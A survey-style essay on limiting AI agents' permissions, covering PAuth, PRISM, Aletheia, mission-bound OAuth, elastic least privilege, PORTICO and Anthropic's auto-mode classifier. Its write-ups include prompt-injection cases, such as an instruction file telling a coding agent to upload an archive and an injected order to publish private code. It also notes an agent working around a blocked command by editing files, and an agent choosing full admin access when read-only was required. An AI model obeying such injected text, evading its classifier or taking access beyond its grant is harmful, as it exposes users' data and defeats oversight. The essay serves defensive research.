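PAuth, the system in *Beyond OAuth*, works out access from the text of the task, without using the agent's plan. The user signs the text, and each service involved receives it and independently works out which calls the task implies. For example, a user writes that if the balance on a Citi credit card is over 1,000 dollars, the agent should pay a quarter of it from a Chase account.

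1. A language model on Chase's server translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. Ordinary software cuts this program down to the parts that determine the transfer. The result, called a slice, is a transfer of balance/4 to the Citi card, on condition that the balance is over 1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records both the number and the call that produced it.
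4. The agent requests the transfer and attaches the envelope. Chase checks the signature, confirms that 1,200 is over 1,000, and calculates that a quarter is 300.

Chase accepts a transfer of 300 dollars to the Citi card. If the agent requests 301 dollars or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first.

Only the translation uses a language model. That model receives the signed task and the tool descriptions but no emails or web pages, so instructions a stranger has hidden in those can't reach it. If the model still hasn't produced a program in the right format after two retries, the server authorizes nothing in advance and prompts the user about each call.

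PAuth can enforce limits on payees and amounts without anyone writing a wrapper tool, but it would probably fit the Friday invoice job badly. The restricted language has no loops, so the model has to write out each repeated step, and nobody knows how many invoices are due until the agent queries the database. Notices are also a problem if the agent composes each email itself, because the mail server can't predict the text and has to prompt the user. A fixed template would avoid that.

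To test PAuth, its developers built AuthBench on top of AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. AuthBench has 100 ordinary tasks and 634 bad calls, which change an argument, substitute another tool or skip a condition. PAuth let all 100 tasks through without asking the user for approval and stopped all 634 bad calls until the user approved them. However, the developers wrote this test for their own system, and they assumed that every task is unambiguous and that users read each one carefully before signing it.

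Surapani and colleagues object that slicing a task can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt could make the slice too broad. *Beyond OAuth* treats ambiguity as a separate problem, since OAuth grants too much even when a task is perfectly clear. That is a good argument for preferring PAuth to OAuth, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The agent could read its interpretation back to the user before the user signs, but the user may not notice a mistake. "Fall due within the next seven days" looked clear, but it would have left late-approved invoices unpaid forever, and a user who hadn't thought of that case would probably have confirmed it.

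The design also reduces privacy, because every service has to see the whole text of the task, including parts that concern only other services.

### Predicting permissions from a task description

Both systems need a detailed plan or a precise request. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests a cruder method that a company could run on its own computers. The agent gets a permission only if three checks all allow it: a fixed ceiling for the department, a classifier that reads the task description, and a set of rules against dangerous combinations.

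The dataset contains 600 invented tasks from six departments of a fictional company, each labeled with which of 15 permissions it needs. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. For comparison, Noyan prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger model, with a description of the permissions and six examples.

| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
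|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one unnecessary permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks that lack at least one necessary permission | 21% | 11% |
| Precision (share of granted permissions that were necessary, averaged over permission types) | 0.897 | 0.842 |

The small model errs towards refusing and the large one towards granting. The system can use a different confidence threshold for each of three risk levels, so a company can require more confidence for riskier permissions.

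Noyan's headline figure is the share of all permissions, weighted by risk, that the system withholds. The department ceiling alone withholds 27.9%, and adding the classifier raises this to 84.4%, which suggests that a department or role is far too broad a unit for deciding access. But the figure also counts permissions that the system wrongly withholds, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. It should be read alongside the 21% of tasks that lacked a permission they needed.

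Before the experiments, Noyan decided that real use would require fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a permission and precision of at least 0.90. None of the twelve pairings of model and thresholds met this standard. The rules against combinations added no measurable benefit when used with the classifier. Without it, they cut access by 11.5–13.6% in three departments but also blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

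Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can influence the task description can make the classifier grant too much access. Even when the classifier is correct, its 15 permissions are too coarse to specify which supplier the agent may pay.

### Can a language model tell what a task needs?

MiniScope, PAuth and Noyan's system all depend on a language model to interpret the task. MiniScope's solver works from a plan the agent wrote, PAuth's slices come from a model's translation, and Noyan's classifier is itself a model. If the model misreads the task, the exact methods in the rest of the system can't correct the mistake.

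Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tested this ability directly. They gave models 120 realistic tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. For each task, the model saw the instruction and the environment and had to write a policy that states which files the agent may read, write or execute. Human reviewers had checked the correct permissions. Automatic tests then showed whether the policy was enough for the task and whether an attack could succeed under it. (This benchmark is also called AuthBench but has nothing to do with PAuth's.)

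In the same test, leading models often left out permissions that some step of the task required and granted others that were unused or sensitive. A company could easily correct a model that erred in only one direction by telling it to be stricter or more generous. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites the finding as evidence that authority can't be adjusted along a single scale. More reasoning time didn't help. It made each model more consistent in its own type of error, so the generous models stayed exposed to attack and the strict ones kept causing tasks to fail.

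Yan and colleagues attribute the problem to the format of the question, which requires the model to find every necessary permission and reject every unnecessary one in a single answer. They split the question in two. The model first simulates the task step by step and lists everything the agent might access. It then checks whether each entry has a basis in the task and how sensitive it is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and attacks succeeded less often with every model. The second step closely resembles the KAOS rule that a permission is kept only if some goal depends on it.

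PAuth's translators made no mistakes while these models made many, most likely because the tasks were different. "Pay a quarter of my balance" nearly specifies the calls, so the server only has to rewrite them. An instruction to repair a program leaves out most of the files that matter, and the agent discovers them as it works. If so, computing access from the text works best for tasks that are already close to being programs, which are also the tasks where the goal-based method works best.

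In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use less of the authority available to it. This training changes how an agent uses the access it has been granted, but it doesn't determine which access to grant.

### Why logs show use and not need

A company could look at what its agents do instead of relying on predictions. Role mining, an established technique for this, takes a table of which people hold or use which permissions and finds a small number of roles (bundles of permissions) that reproduce the table. For agents, this would mean connecting every tool for a month, then keeping the ones that appear in the logs.

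Agents use tools they could do without, so using a tool doesn't show that they need it. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an operations assistant with 47 tools. One of its regular jobs is to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. In 31% of runs with full access, it searched the logs through a terminal. A terminal is one of the most dangerous tools an agent can have, and access based on those runs would include it. But when Luo and colleagues removed the terminal, the assistant read copies of the logs in cloud storage instead and completed the job about as often as before.

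Logs can also make a necessary tool look useless. The invoice agent might need its message channel to the clerk only when the bank refuses a payment. If the bank refuses none that month, the channel won't appear in the logs. A new agent has no logs to use. And if the model tends to choose the more powerful of two tools, as many did in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, the logs will make that tool look necessary even when the weaker one would do.

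Luo and colleagues compared a standard role-mining algorithm with full access on three sets of test tasks. Agents with mined roles completed 64.2% of tasks, against 79.4% with full access, because the algorithm removed tools they needed. These agents still held 21 tools each on average, including many they didn't need.

### Taking a tool away

PRISM, Luo and colleagues' own method, replaces observation with experiment. For a tool t, a task τ and a set S of other available tools, they define counterfactual necessity as

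N(t | τ, S) = P(success | do(S and t available), τ) − P(success | do(S available, t removed), τ).

The "do" comes from causal inference and means that the experimenter sets which tools are available, instead of observing which ones the agent happens to use. This is easy in a sandbox, a test environment that resets after each run.

In the bug-report job, the assistant succeeded with probability 0.93 when it had all its tools and 0.05 without the tool that reads cloud files. The necessity of that tool is therefore 0.93 − 0.05 = 0.88. For the tool that submits the report, it is 0.93 − 0.08 = 0.85. Removing the terminal, the tool that deletes cloud files, or the tool that sends email made no difference beyond noise.

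The set S matters because tools can replace each other. Suppose the invoice agent could find a supplier's contact address in either the invoice database or the payee records. Each source then has a necessity of zero when the other is available, but if both are removed, the agent can't notify anyone. The company therefore can't measure each tool once and remove every tool that scores zero. It would have to test combinations of tools, and 47 tools have about 140 trillion combinations.

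PRISM deals with this in four steps:

1. It runs the tasks in the sandbox, first with every tool and then with selected subsets. It favours subsets where the outcome is uncertain, risky tools are present and few tools remain.
2. It trains a model on the outcomes to predict the chance of success for any task with any subset.
3. It groups similar tasks into roles, each with its own set of tools. A second model reads the description of a new task and assigns it to a role.
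4. It adjusts each role's tools so that an attacker who hijacks one of them can reach as few high-risk tools as possible.

The evaluation covered 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks: AgentDojo, τ-bench and ToolEmu. Luo and colleagues allowed 512 sandbox runs per benchmark, or only three to seven per task, so the method relies mostly on its predictive model. The model's predictions were right 88.7% of the time when one or two tools were missing and 81.4% when only 20–40% of the tools were left. The second figure matters more because the final roles keep about a fifth of the tools.

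| | Full access | Role mining | Progent | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tools per role or session | 45.7 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 64.2% | 76.3% | 78.2% |
| High-risk tools an attacker can reach | 100% | 58.6% | 33.8% | 15.9% |

PRISM cut the number of tools per role by 78.3%. Task success fell by only 1.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Luo and colleagues also ran the 486 prompt injections that come with AgentDojo. At least one high-risk action went through in 58.2% of cases with full access, 20.5% with the rule-based checker Progent, and 6.1% with PRISM. Luo and colleagues wrote Progent's rules themselves, so better rules might have narrowed the gap.

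The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, all models from 2024. Results differed little between the four, but whether a tool is necessary depends partly on the agent. A more capable model finds more ways around a missing tool, so an access list based on trials with an old model may give a new one more than it needs. The company should probably repeat the trials whenever it changes models. It should also check how the agent completed the task without the tool. Reading copies of the logs was safer than using the terminal, but a trial that records only success would also count a more dangerous workaround as a success.

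### What counts as success

Trials still depend on goals, because someone has to write a test for whether the agent succeeded. If the company removes items from the invoice agent's access list one at a time, it needs such a test to tell whether the agent still succeeds after each removal.

| Removed | The test checks only that due, approved invoices get paid | The test also checks that nothing else gets paid and that suppliers get their notices |
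|---|---|---|
| approval status | can pass, if the agent pays every due invoice | fails |
| sending email | passes | fails |
| messages to the clerk | passes | passes, unless it includes a refused payment and checks that the clerk hears of it |

With the first test, the company would conclude that the agent doesn't need to know which invoices the manager approved. Leaving an Avoid goal out of the test causes the same problem as leaving it out of a goal model, because the agent loses the information it needs to tell when not to act.

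The last row shows that the list of obstacles is useful here too, because trials can miss rare ones. Luo and colleagues used 64 runs with tools removed for the bug-report job. If the bank refuses a payment in one run out of 200, the chance that 64 runs include no refusal is 0.995^64, or about 73%. The company should therefore make the sandbox refuse some payments on purpose.

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses removal for a narrower purpose, detecting malicious instruction files. Coding agents read instruction files in the projects they work on, and an attacker can plant a request in such a file. In the paper's example, a developer wants a function renamed, but the file instructs the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. Aletheia extracts the permissions that the file requests, runs the agent with all of them, then repeats the run with one missing. If the resulting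 program passes its tests both times, the permission was unnecessary for that task and Aletheia flags the file. It caught all 314 attack files and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones, taking 44 seconds and costing 22 cents per file on average.

Shi and colleagues insist that the tests must not come from the file under inspection, since an attacker could then define the upload as part of the job. They also check that each removal actually reduces access, because deleting the permission to read one file has no effect if the agent can still read the whole folder.

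Their method relies on a difference between success and failure that applies to any trial of this kind. A single success without a permission proves that the agent can do that task without it, but a single failure proves much less, because the agent might have failed anyway. Removing permissions is therefore better for finding surplus ones than for confirming necessary ones, which takes repeated runs.

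### Reading necessity off the tools' descriptions

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, look for causal necessity without running experiments. In their method, risk-aware causal gating, every tool has a contract that lists what must be true before its use, what it makes true, how risky it is and what approval it requires. Software searches for the cheapest chain of tools that leads from the current state to the goal. The price of a chain is

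Σ cost + λ · Σ risk,

where risk is 0 for reading, 1 for changes that the user can reverse and 4 for actions such as sending, deleting or paying. A higher λ makes the software accept a longer chain to avoid a risky tool. If the chain still includes one, that tool stays hidden from the agent until a trusted source has recorded the approval. For example, the agent can't see the tool for sending email until the recipient has been confirmed.

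On Iyer and Babu's own benchmark, this stopped every injected attempt to use a targeted high-risk tool, and agents still completed tasks that legitimately required approval. Tests with seven commercial and open-weight models showed the same pattern. The protection failed when they let the injected text forge the approval, so the method depends on ensuring that nothing the agent reads can be used to grant approval.

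The contracts closely resemble the preconditions and postconditions of KAOS operations. Someone still has to write them, but once per tool instead of once per task, which is much less work for an assistant that handles many different requests.

### Reasons, and tasks nobody has tried

Advocates of goal models will object that most of these methods don't give a reason a person can review for each permission. Noyan's classifier produces only a confidence score. PRISM's 0.88 shows that the assistant fails without a tool, but not which goal the tool serves. If the company later drops a goal, it has to run new trials to find out which permissions it can remove.

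The objection applies to some methods more than others. A PAuth slice is quite readable, and MiniScope can link each permission to a planned call, although the plan may not explain why the call is there. PRISM gives an administrator several sets of tools to choose from. In the bug-report job, one set replaced creating a new report with commenting on an existing one, and the administrator picked the set that suited the team's habits. Supporters of trials can also reply that a written reason may be wrong. A goal model might list the payee records as necessary when the agent can manage without them, and nobody would find out until they ran the agent without them. This reply is strong when the aim is to remove surplus access, but weaker for an auditor who wants to know what the remaining access is for.

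A more serious weakness of trials is that they cover only the tasks someone tried. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a stable mix of tasks and that real tools return messier data than a sandbox does. As a safeguard, when the second model can't confidently assign a task to a role, the agent gets only the tools that the two likeliest roles share, and the user has to approve the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions, but those tests used the same benchmarks that the roles came from. Luo and colleagues expect these approvals to become the main burden on people when there are many new kinds of task.

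Methods that start from the text do better here because they compute a fresh answer for every request, but nobody has checked that answer. The company learns that a permission is missing when the task fails, which in Noyan's test would have happened about one time in five. Noyan's classifier also still has the coverage problem, because it learned from 500 tasks at the same fictional company and might do worse elsewhere. A goal model can't be used for a task that no one has analysed.

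The published numbers make it hard to tell which method is best. Most of these systems were scored on benchmarks that their own developers built, and Surapani and colleagues note that the field has no agreed criteria. They would count wrong refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system stops, so a perfect score against 634 bad calls would be only part of their evaluation.

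For a job as regular as the invoices, the company can use a goal model and trials together. The derived list has eight items, six to read and two to write. Twenty runs with the full list and twenty with each item removed make 180 runs, which would take a little over an hour at the speed of Luo and colleagues' sandbox. If the success rate doesn't fall when an item is removed, either the agent doesn't need that item or the test has left out a goal.

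## Granting access in stages while the work goes on

Goal models, permission solvers and sandbox trials are all ways to decide, before an agent starts, what it may do. That may be impossible for much agent work. A coding assistant fixing a failing build might trace the error to a library in another company repository, one nobody would have thought to give it access to. Chen (2026) notes in *Authorization use cases* that the permissions a task requires may emerge only as the agent plans and carries out its steps. If the company fixes the list in advance, it can include everything the assistant might need, which means granting a lot of access, or only what the assistant will certainly need, which often won't be enough.

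Most of the time, even a correct list of permissions grants more access than the agent needs. The invoice agent needs to order payments for a few minutes on a Friday, but a fixed list lets it do so all week.

The alternative is to start the agent with very little access, add more when the work requires it, and remove what was added afterwards. The weakest part of this approach is the decision about each addition, which a person or an automated system has to make.

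### From a request to an approved mission

*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes an extension to OAuth that ties an agent's tokens to one approved task, called a mission. In the draft's example, an agent must reconcile a company's third-quarter invoices and post adjustments under 500 dollars.

1. The agent's program submits an intent, which states the goal, the systems involved, any limits and an expiry date.
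2. The authorization server, which issues the tokens, derives concrete authority from the intent, such as reading invoices issued in the third quarter and writing journal entries up to the limit.
3. A person reads the derived authority and approves it. The server records the task and the authority, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each, so that an auditor can detect later changes.
4. Each token the agent receives carries all or part of the approved authority, and the accounting system checks it. Once the mission expires or someone revokes it, the server issues no more tokens.

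The agent can't widen its own mission. More authority requires a new approval and a new mission, so text the agent reads while working can't cause the server to grant more.

The second step, turning approved intent into correctly bounded requests for access, is the hard one, and the article *open world oauth still needs mission shaping* calls it "mission shaping". McGuinness leaves the derivation to each server's own policy, so two servers may derive different authority from the same intent. Where different vendors' systems have to agree, the draft recommends that the agent's program propose concrete permissions and that the server only narrow them. The draft also lets the intent include success criteria, but it forbids the server from deriving authority from them because they are free text for people to read. The goal-based method does derive what the agent may change from the success condition,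 which it can do because an analyst has written that condition precisely. The two approaches fit together quite well, since a goal model could supply the contents of McGuinness's record of what someone approved.

Hardt (2026) describes a looser arrangement in *AAuth Mission*. The agent proposes a mission, and an authority approves and adds to it, then evaluates every later access request against that mission. This can allow for needs that nobody listed at the start, but the authority must make a new judgement for each request.

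Advocates of mission shaping also recommend splitting a mission into stages. In the first stage, the agent can read the relevant systems but can't change anything or contact anyone outside. Its findings determine what it may do in the second stage, which must still serve the approved purpose. A person must approve any action that can't be undone. In the reconciliation job, the agent might read the invoices, find 14 mismatches, and then receive permission to adjust those 14 entries.

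A read-only stage limits the damage a misled agent can do while it reads, but a malicious document can still influence what the agent requests next. The server should therefore check the 14 mismatches against the accounts itself before it grants the second stage.

The same advocates accept that this works best when the systems and steps are known. When an agent browses the web and writes to strangers, they want safety to depend more on the limits of its environment than on its stated purpose. These limits include short-lived credentials, an isolated browser and a check on outgoing messages. McGuinness gives a good reason for this approach, which is that an agent following injected instructions can still read anything it is allowed to read for its mission and write it anywhere it is allowed to write.

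Web browsers have a similar history. Internet Explorer sorted sites into zones with different permissions, and companies tended to move sites that didn't work into the trusted zone. Modern browsers rely mainly on isolating web pages from each other and from the rest of the computer. Even with environmental limits, someone still has to know what the task is for, because whoever sets up the check on outgoing messages has to decide which messages are acceptable.

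### Putting a price on access

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which an agent pays for extra access by the minute. The idea was first meant for people, and a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, suggested giving intelligence staff a budget of risk tokens. One token would stand for the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document on a screen for a day.

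In the version for agents, each agent permanently holds a small baseline. Its owner sets an envelope, the most it can obtain without a change of policy. The organisation sets a ceiling, which forbids certain combinations outright. Within these limits the agent leases permissions, and the cost per minute is

ρ = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + ...),

with one term for each leased permission.

- w is the power of the permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration.
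- h starts at 1 and rises with each recent request, including refused ones, so a burst of requests soon becomes expensive.
- s, the stiffness, rises as the session approaches the ceiling.

The main ceiling in their example forbids one session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things. If φ is the share of these properties that the session already has, the stiffness s is 1/(1 − φ), which gives 1.5 with one property and 3 with two. The agent can't get the third. The session keeps these properties after the agent gives a permission back, because whatever the agent has read is still in its context.

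The agent sees these prices before it chooses an action. Suppose a coding assistant's baseline lets it read public bug reports, which count as untrusted input. Reading the code of a public repository then costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute, while reading and writing it costs (1 + 3) × 3 = 12. In a simulated repair, the assistant reads for six minutes, adds write access for another six, and returns both permissions. This costs 93 units, compared with 240 for holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start.

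In a second simulation, an injected instruction tells the assistant to collect the user's private code and publish it. The assistant requests one private repository a minute, and the rate at which it uses its budget climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth. Too little budget remains for the ninth. The user receives a single request for 22 private repositories, which should look odd during a job to summarise bug reports. About 18 minutes after the first request, the budget runs out and the system withdraws all eight repositories. The ceiling blocks both attempts to publish, including one made after the assistant has lost its read access.

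Both runs show how the rules behave with parameters that Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration. No language model took part. What they can guarantee is a bound on exposure. If e is the total power of the leased permissions, b the budget at the start and r the refill rate, then over any period of length t

∫ e dt ≤ b + r·t + any extra budget the owner approves.

The bound holds whatever the model does, as long as every route to a tool passes through the system that issues credentials, although slow revocation can let the agent exceed it slightly. The bound is still fairly loose. With the example's full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, an agent can spend 900 units in an hour. At a stiffness of 3, and ignoring the surcharge for repeated requests, that is enough for read access to five private repositories for the whole hour, and copying one takes seconds. In the simulated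 attack, the ceiling kept the code private, and the budget only limited how much of it the assistant could read.

The ceiling can also block legitimate work. The manager's notes on a held invoice are sensitive and may contain text pasted from a supplier's email. After reading them, the invoice agent could not send the delay notice in the same session. Parkinson and colleagues would let the owner approve a one-time exception, or let a trusted step pass cleaned-up data to a separate session. The tool that returns only shareable reasons could perform that step.

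Designers of the human schemes expected employees to save their budgets because heavy spenders were more likely to be audited, but this incentive doesn't apply to an agent. Parkinson and colleagues say the central open question is whether agents will respond to prices. They propose an experiment that compares no price signal, a plain instruction to use less privilege, visible prices, and visible prices with an enforced budget.

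The nearest evidence comes from Tu and Tu, who added a penalty for unnecessary authority to a small model's training. The model then completed the task safely in 98.5% of test runs, up from 64.4%. They tested the best of three training runs, and the other two reached only about 86% on a smaller set of tasks. So a model can learn to avoid excess access, at least in the kind of environment it trained in. It is unclear whether an ordinary model would respond to a list of penalties for access.

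### Taking access back when a subgoal is done

A lease lasts until its time runs out, even if the agent finished with the permission long before. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) instead ties access to the work. Its system, PORTICO, sits between a coding agent and its tools and follows a written contract for each task. The contract lists what the agent gets at the start, what it may request later, what ends each grant, and what it may never have.

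In the main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it over into a second.

1. The agent starts with the first file, its test, and the command that runs the test.
2. It requests the second file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues handles, which are temporary references that each work only for one resource and one kind of action.
3. The agent reads and edits the second file through its handles.
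4. The tests pass, and PORTICO withdraws the handles.
5. If the agent tries an old handle again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

A request for the project's packaging notes fails at every step, because the contract has no rule that allows it. PORTICO ignores the agent's claims about its progress. A grant ends when PORTICO's own test run succeeds, when the workflow software moves to another phase, or when an authenticated person revokes it. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could keep its access by never reporting that it had finished.

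Santos-Grueiro ran 37 coding tasks five times each with Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight model. Many of the tasks required something outside the starting access.

| | Starting access only | PORTICO with grants | Broad access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 21% | 87% | 97% |
| Runs that stayed in scope | 100% | 100% | 92% |

The contract already named everything the agent might request, so a fixed list of those items would probably have been sufficient too. The result therefore gives less support than it seems to for the view that a fixed list is either too small or too large. PORTICO reduces how long the agent holds each item, but it doesn't find needs that nobody foresaw. Its perfect scores for scope are also partly automatic, since the contract it enforced also defined the scope.

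To test revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same access at the same times but never revoked it. When the agent tried to reread a file after the subgoal had closed, PORTICO refused all 10 attempts and the other version allowed all 10. In six tests with forbidden writes, PORTICO again refused every time and the other version allowed every write. The tests confirm that the mechanism works, though a system that never revokes access was bound to fail them. How often a real agent would misuse leftover access is still unknown.

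Revocation can also stop an agent from finishing. In 42 trials on real software projects, agents completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 when grants stayed open. Some contracts closed a grant too early or had no way to reopen it, and some models didn't request it again. Agents using PORTICO completed all 14 tasks in another set from real projects, so how often revocation prevents completion depends a lot on the contract and the model.

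Withdrawing a handle doesn't erase what the agent has read. PORTICO can stop the agent from reading a confidential file twice, but after one reading the agent could still repeat the contents through any outgoing channel it holds. The session properties in elastic least privilege address that problem, and a company could use them alongside PORTICO.

### Who approves the next stage

PORTICO can grant access without asking anyone because a person has written the rules in advance. If no rule covers a request, a person has to decide whether to grant it, and people make these decisions rather poorly.

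The 93% approval figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which gives it as a reason for replacing many of the prompts in the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97%. To find out how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

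The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. And Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Still, the testers caught only one in seven, and I would not rely on prompts even if real developers caught three times as many.

Many users also turn a temporary permission into a permanent one. By June 2026, about half of the active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

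Anthropic's replacement is a classifier, a language model that evaluates each risky action before it runs. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls, so neither can influence its decision. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass rechecks what the first one flagged. Together they wrongly block only 0.4% of ordinary calls. The share of dangerous actions they miss varies with the test.

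| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| The commands in the experiment with testers | 11% |
| Outside testing that Tu and Tu cite | up to 81% |

With only 52 real cases, the true rate could easily be 10% or 30% rather than the measured 17%. In the outside testing, over a third of the actions were of kinds the classifier doesn't check. Anthropic's design lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, and an agent can sometimes edit a file to do what the classifier would have blocked as a command.

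According to Anthropic, when the classifier misses a dangerous action, it has usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user agreed to the action. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier takes this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Every staged system has to decide at each step whether an earlier approval covers the current action, and a chat log is a poor basis for that decision.

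The agent should not decide how much access to request. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control, and a classifier stopped it.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. They may reject a plan because it is bad engineering rather than unsafe, but they are evidently reading it. A company that wants people to approve each stage of access should probably ask about a few large steps in plain language and never about single commands.

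### Taking the stages from the goals

An advocate of goal models can reply that the goals already say where the stages begin and end. Take an Achieve goal of the form C ⇒ ◊≤d T. The agent has no reason to act before C is true, and once T is true it has finished. So the write access for that goal can open when C becomes true and close when T does. If the time d passes first, the system alerts a person. For the invoice agent, this gives:

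| Stage | Opens when | The agent can | Closes when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | it is Friday | read which invoices are payable | the day's run ends |
| Pay | invoice i is payable and has no order | call pay_invoice for i | the bank has an order for i |
| Notify | the bank has an order for i | send one notice to the contact on file | the mail server has sent it |
| Hand over | the bank refuses the payment | send the invoice number to the clerk | the clerk has the message |

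Ordinary software can check all these conditions in the records of the company, the bank or the mail server, so nobody has to trust the agent's account of its progress. The agent needs no permission prompts, and the only human decision is the manager's approval of each invoice, which the manager has to make anyway.

Staging access adds little for payments, because the pay_invoice wrapper already rejects an invoice that isn't payable or has an order. It helps more with email, which the agent can now use only once, after a payment, and to one address. Staging would help even more if the company had no wrapper and had to give the agent the bank's broad "payments" permission.

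Obstacle analysis supplies the conditions for reopening a stage, which some of PORTICO's contracts lacked. If a payment comes back on Monday because the supplier has closed its account, the Pay stage has already ended, so the company needs another rule that a returned payment also opens the Hand over stage. These rules are a sketch, and nobody has tried them on a running agent, but they have the same form as a PORTICO contract, so a test would be fairly easy to set up.

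Supporters of staged access will answer that the invoice job is too simple an example, and that the real problem is the coding assistant's second repository. A rule can cover some such cases by describing a kind of object instead of naming a specific one, for instance by granting read-only access to "any repository that the failing build lists as a dependency". McGuinness likewise recommends that, when nobody can list a task's objects in advance, the agent be limited by customer, amount or date, and each object be checked when the agent reaches it. But when an agent has to research vendors and contact the promising ones, no record shows which vendors are promising. In that case, a person has to approve the messages, or the environment has to limit the harm a bad one can do.

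## Whether a single smallest set exists

A task may have more than one smallest set of permissions, as at the bank with three overlapping permissions, A, B and C. The phrase "the smallest access for a task" may therefore not refer to a single set.

An agent that has to list payments and create one can hold A and B, which also let it list payees and cancel payments. It can instead hold C alone, which also lets it download receipts but not list payees or cancel payments. C allows fewer operations, but neither grant allows everything the other does, so both are minimal by the definition in Xu. Which one is safer depends on whether the company would rather risk a cancelled payment or a leaked receipt.

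### Finding the minimal grants

To find the minimal grants, write down the permissions that allow each operation in the task:

| Operation | Permissions that allow it |
|---|---|
| list payments | A or C |
| create a payment | B or C |

A sufficient grant needs at least one permission from every row. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set. Only two hitting sets, {C} and {A, B}, would miss a row if any one permission were removed.

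A hitting set can have no redundant permissions and still not be a minimal grant. In the mail example, mail.full alone is such a set, but its footprint contains the combined footprint of mail.read and mail.send. A second step therefore compares footprints and discards any grant whose footprint strictly contains another's. This procedure finds every minimal footprint, because removing a redundant permission from a minimal grant leaves its footprint unchanged.

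A task can have a very large number of minimal grants. If each of a task's 20 operations can be covered by either of two permissions, and each permission brings a different spare operation, there are 2^20 minimal grants, or about a million. Finding the grant with the fewest permissions is a classic NP-hard problem, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Finding the grant with the fewest operations is also NP-hard, because when every permission brings exactly one spare operation of its own, the grant with the fewest operations is also the one with the fewest permissions. *Mining Domain-Based Policies* (2023) cites a proof by Chen and Crampton that a related covering problem, which comes up when administrators map roles between organisations, is NP-hard too.

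A problem that is hard in general can still have easy cases. Xu listed the minimal grants exactly for all 28,809 tasks in the study, and the search never reached its limit. Real tasks involve few operations, and most operations have few alternative permissions (although one Google method has 73). Role mining is similar. The general problem is NP-hard, but *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (2024) solved more than half of a new set of benchmark problems exactly by listing all the candidate roles and using a constraint solver to choose the fewest.

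A company that only wants to know whether it has a choice to make can skip the search. The following check, which follows from Xu's definitions, is fast even for a large catalogue:

1. For each operation outside the task, see whether the permissions that don't cover it would still be enough. If they wouldn't, the operation is unavoidable.
2. Collect all permissions that cover nothing except the task and the unavoidable operations.
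3. If these are enough for the task, their footprint is the single smallest one. Otherwise there are at least two minimal footprints.

In the mail example, the agent has to list messages but can avoid deleting them, so mail.read and mail.send pass the check. In the bank example, the agent can avoid any one of the spare operations but not all of them at once, so the bank's permissions fail the check.

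### What Microsoft's and Google's tables contain

Xu looked for such cases in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data such as mail and files, has 919 permissions. Its table has 22,305 entries for endpoints (the addresses that programs call) across three sign-in modes. The Google tables cover 23,852 methods in 517 interfaces.

The tasks also come from these tables. A Google task is either every operation on one resource, if there are 2 to 25 of them, or a random handful of operations from one interface. A Microsoft task is a group of 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses begin with the same two parts.

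| Tasks | Number | Share with two or more minimal grants |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, on behalf of a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft, application acting as itself | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft, on behalf of a personal user | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random operations | 25,020 | 3.4–4.0% |

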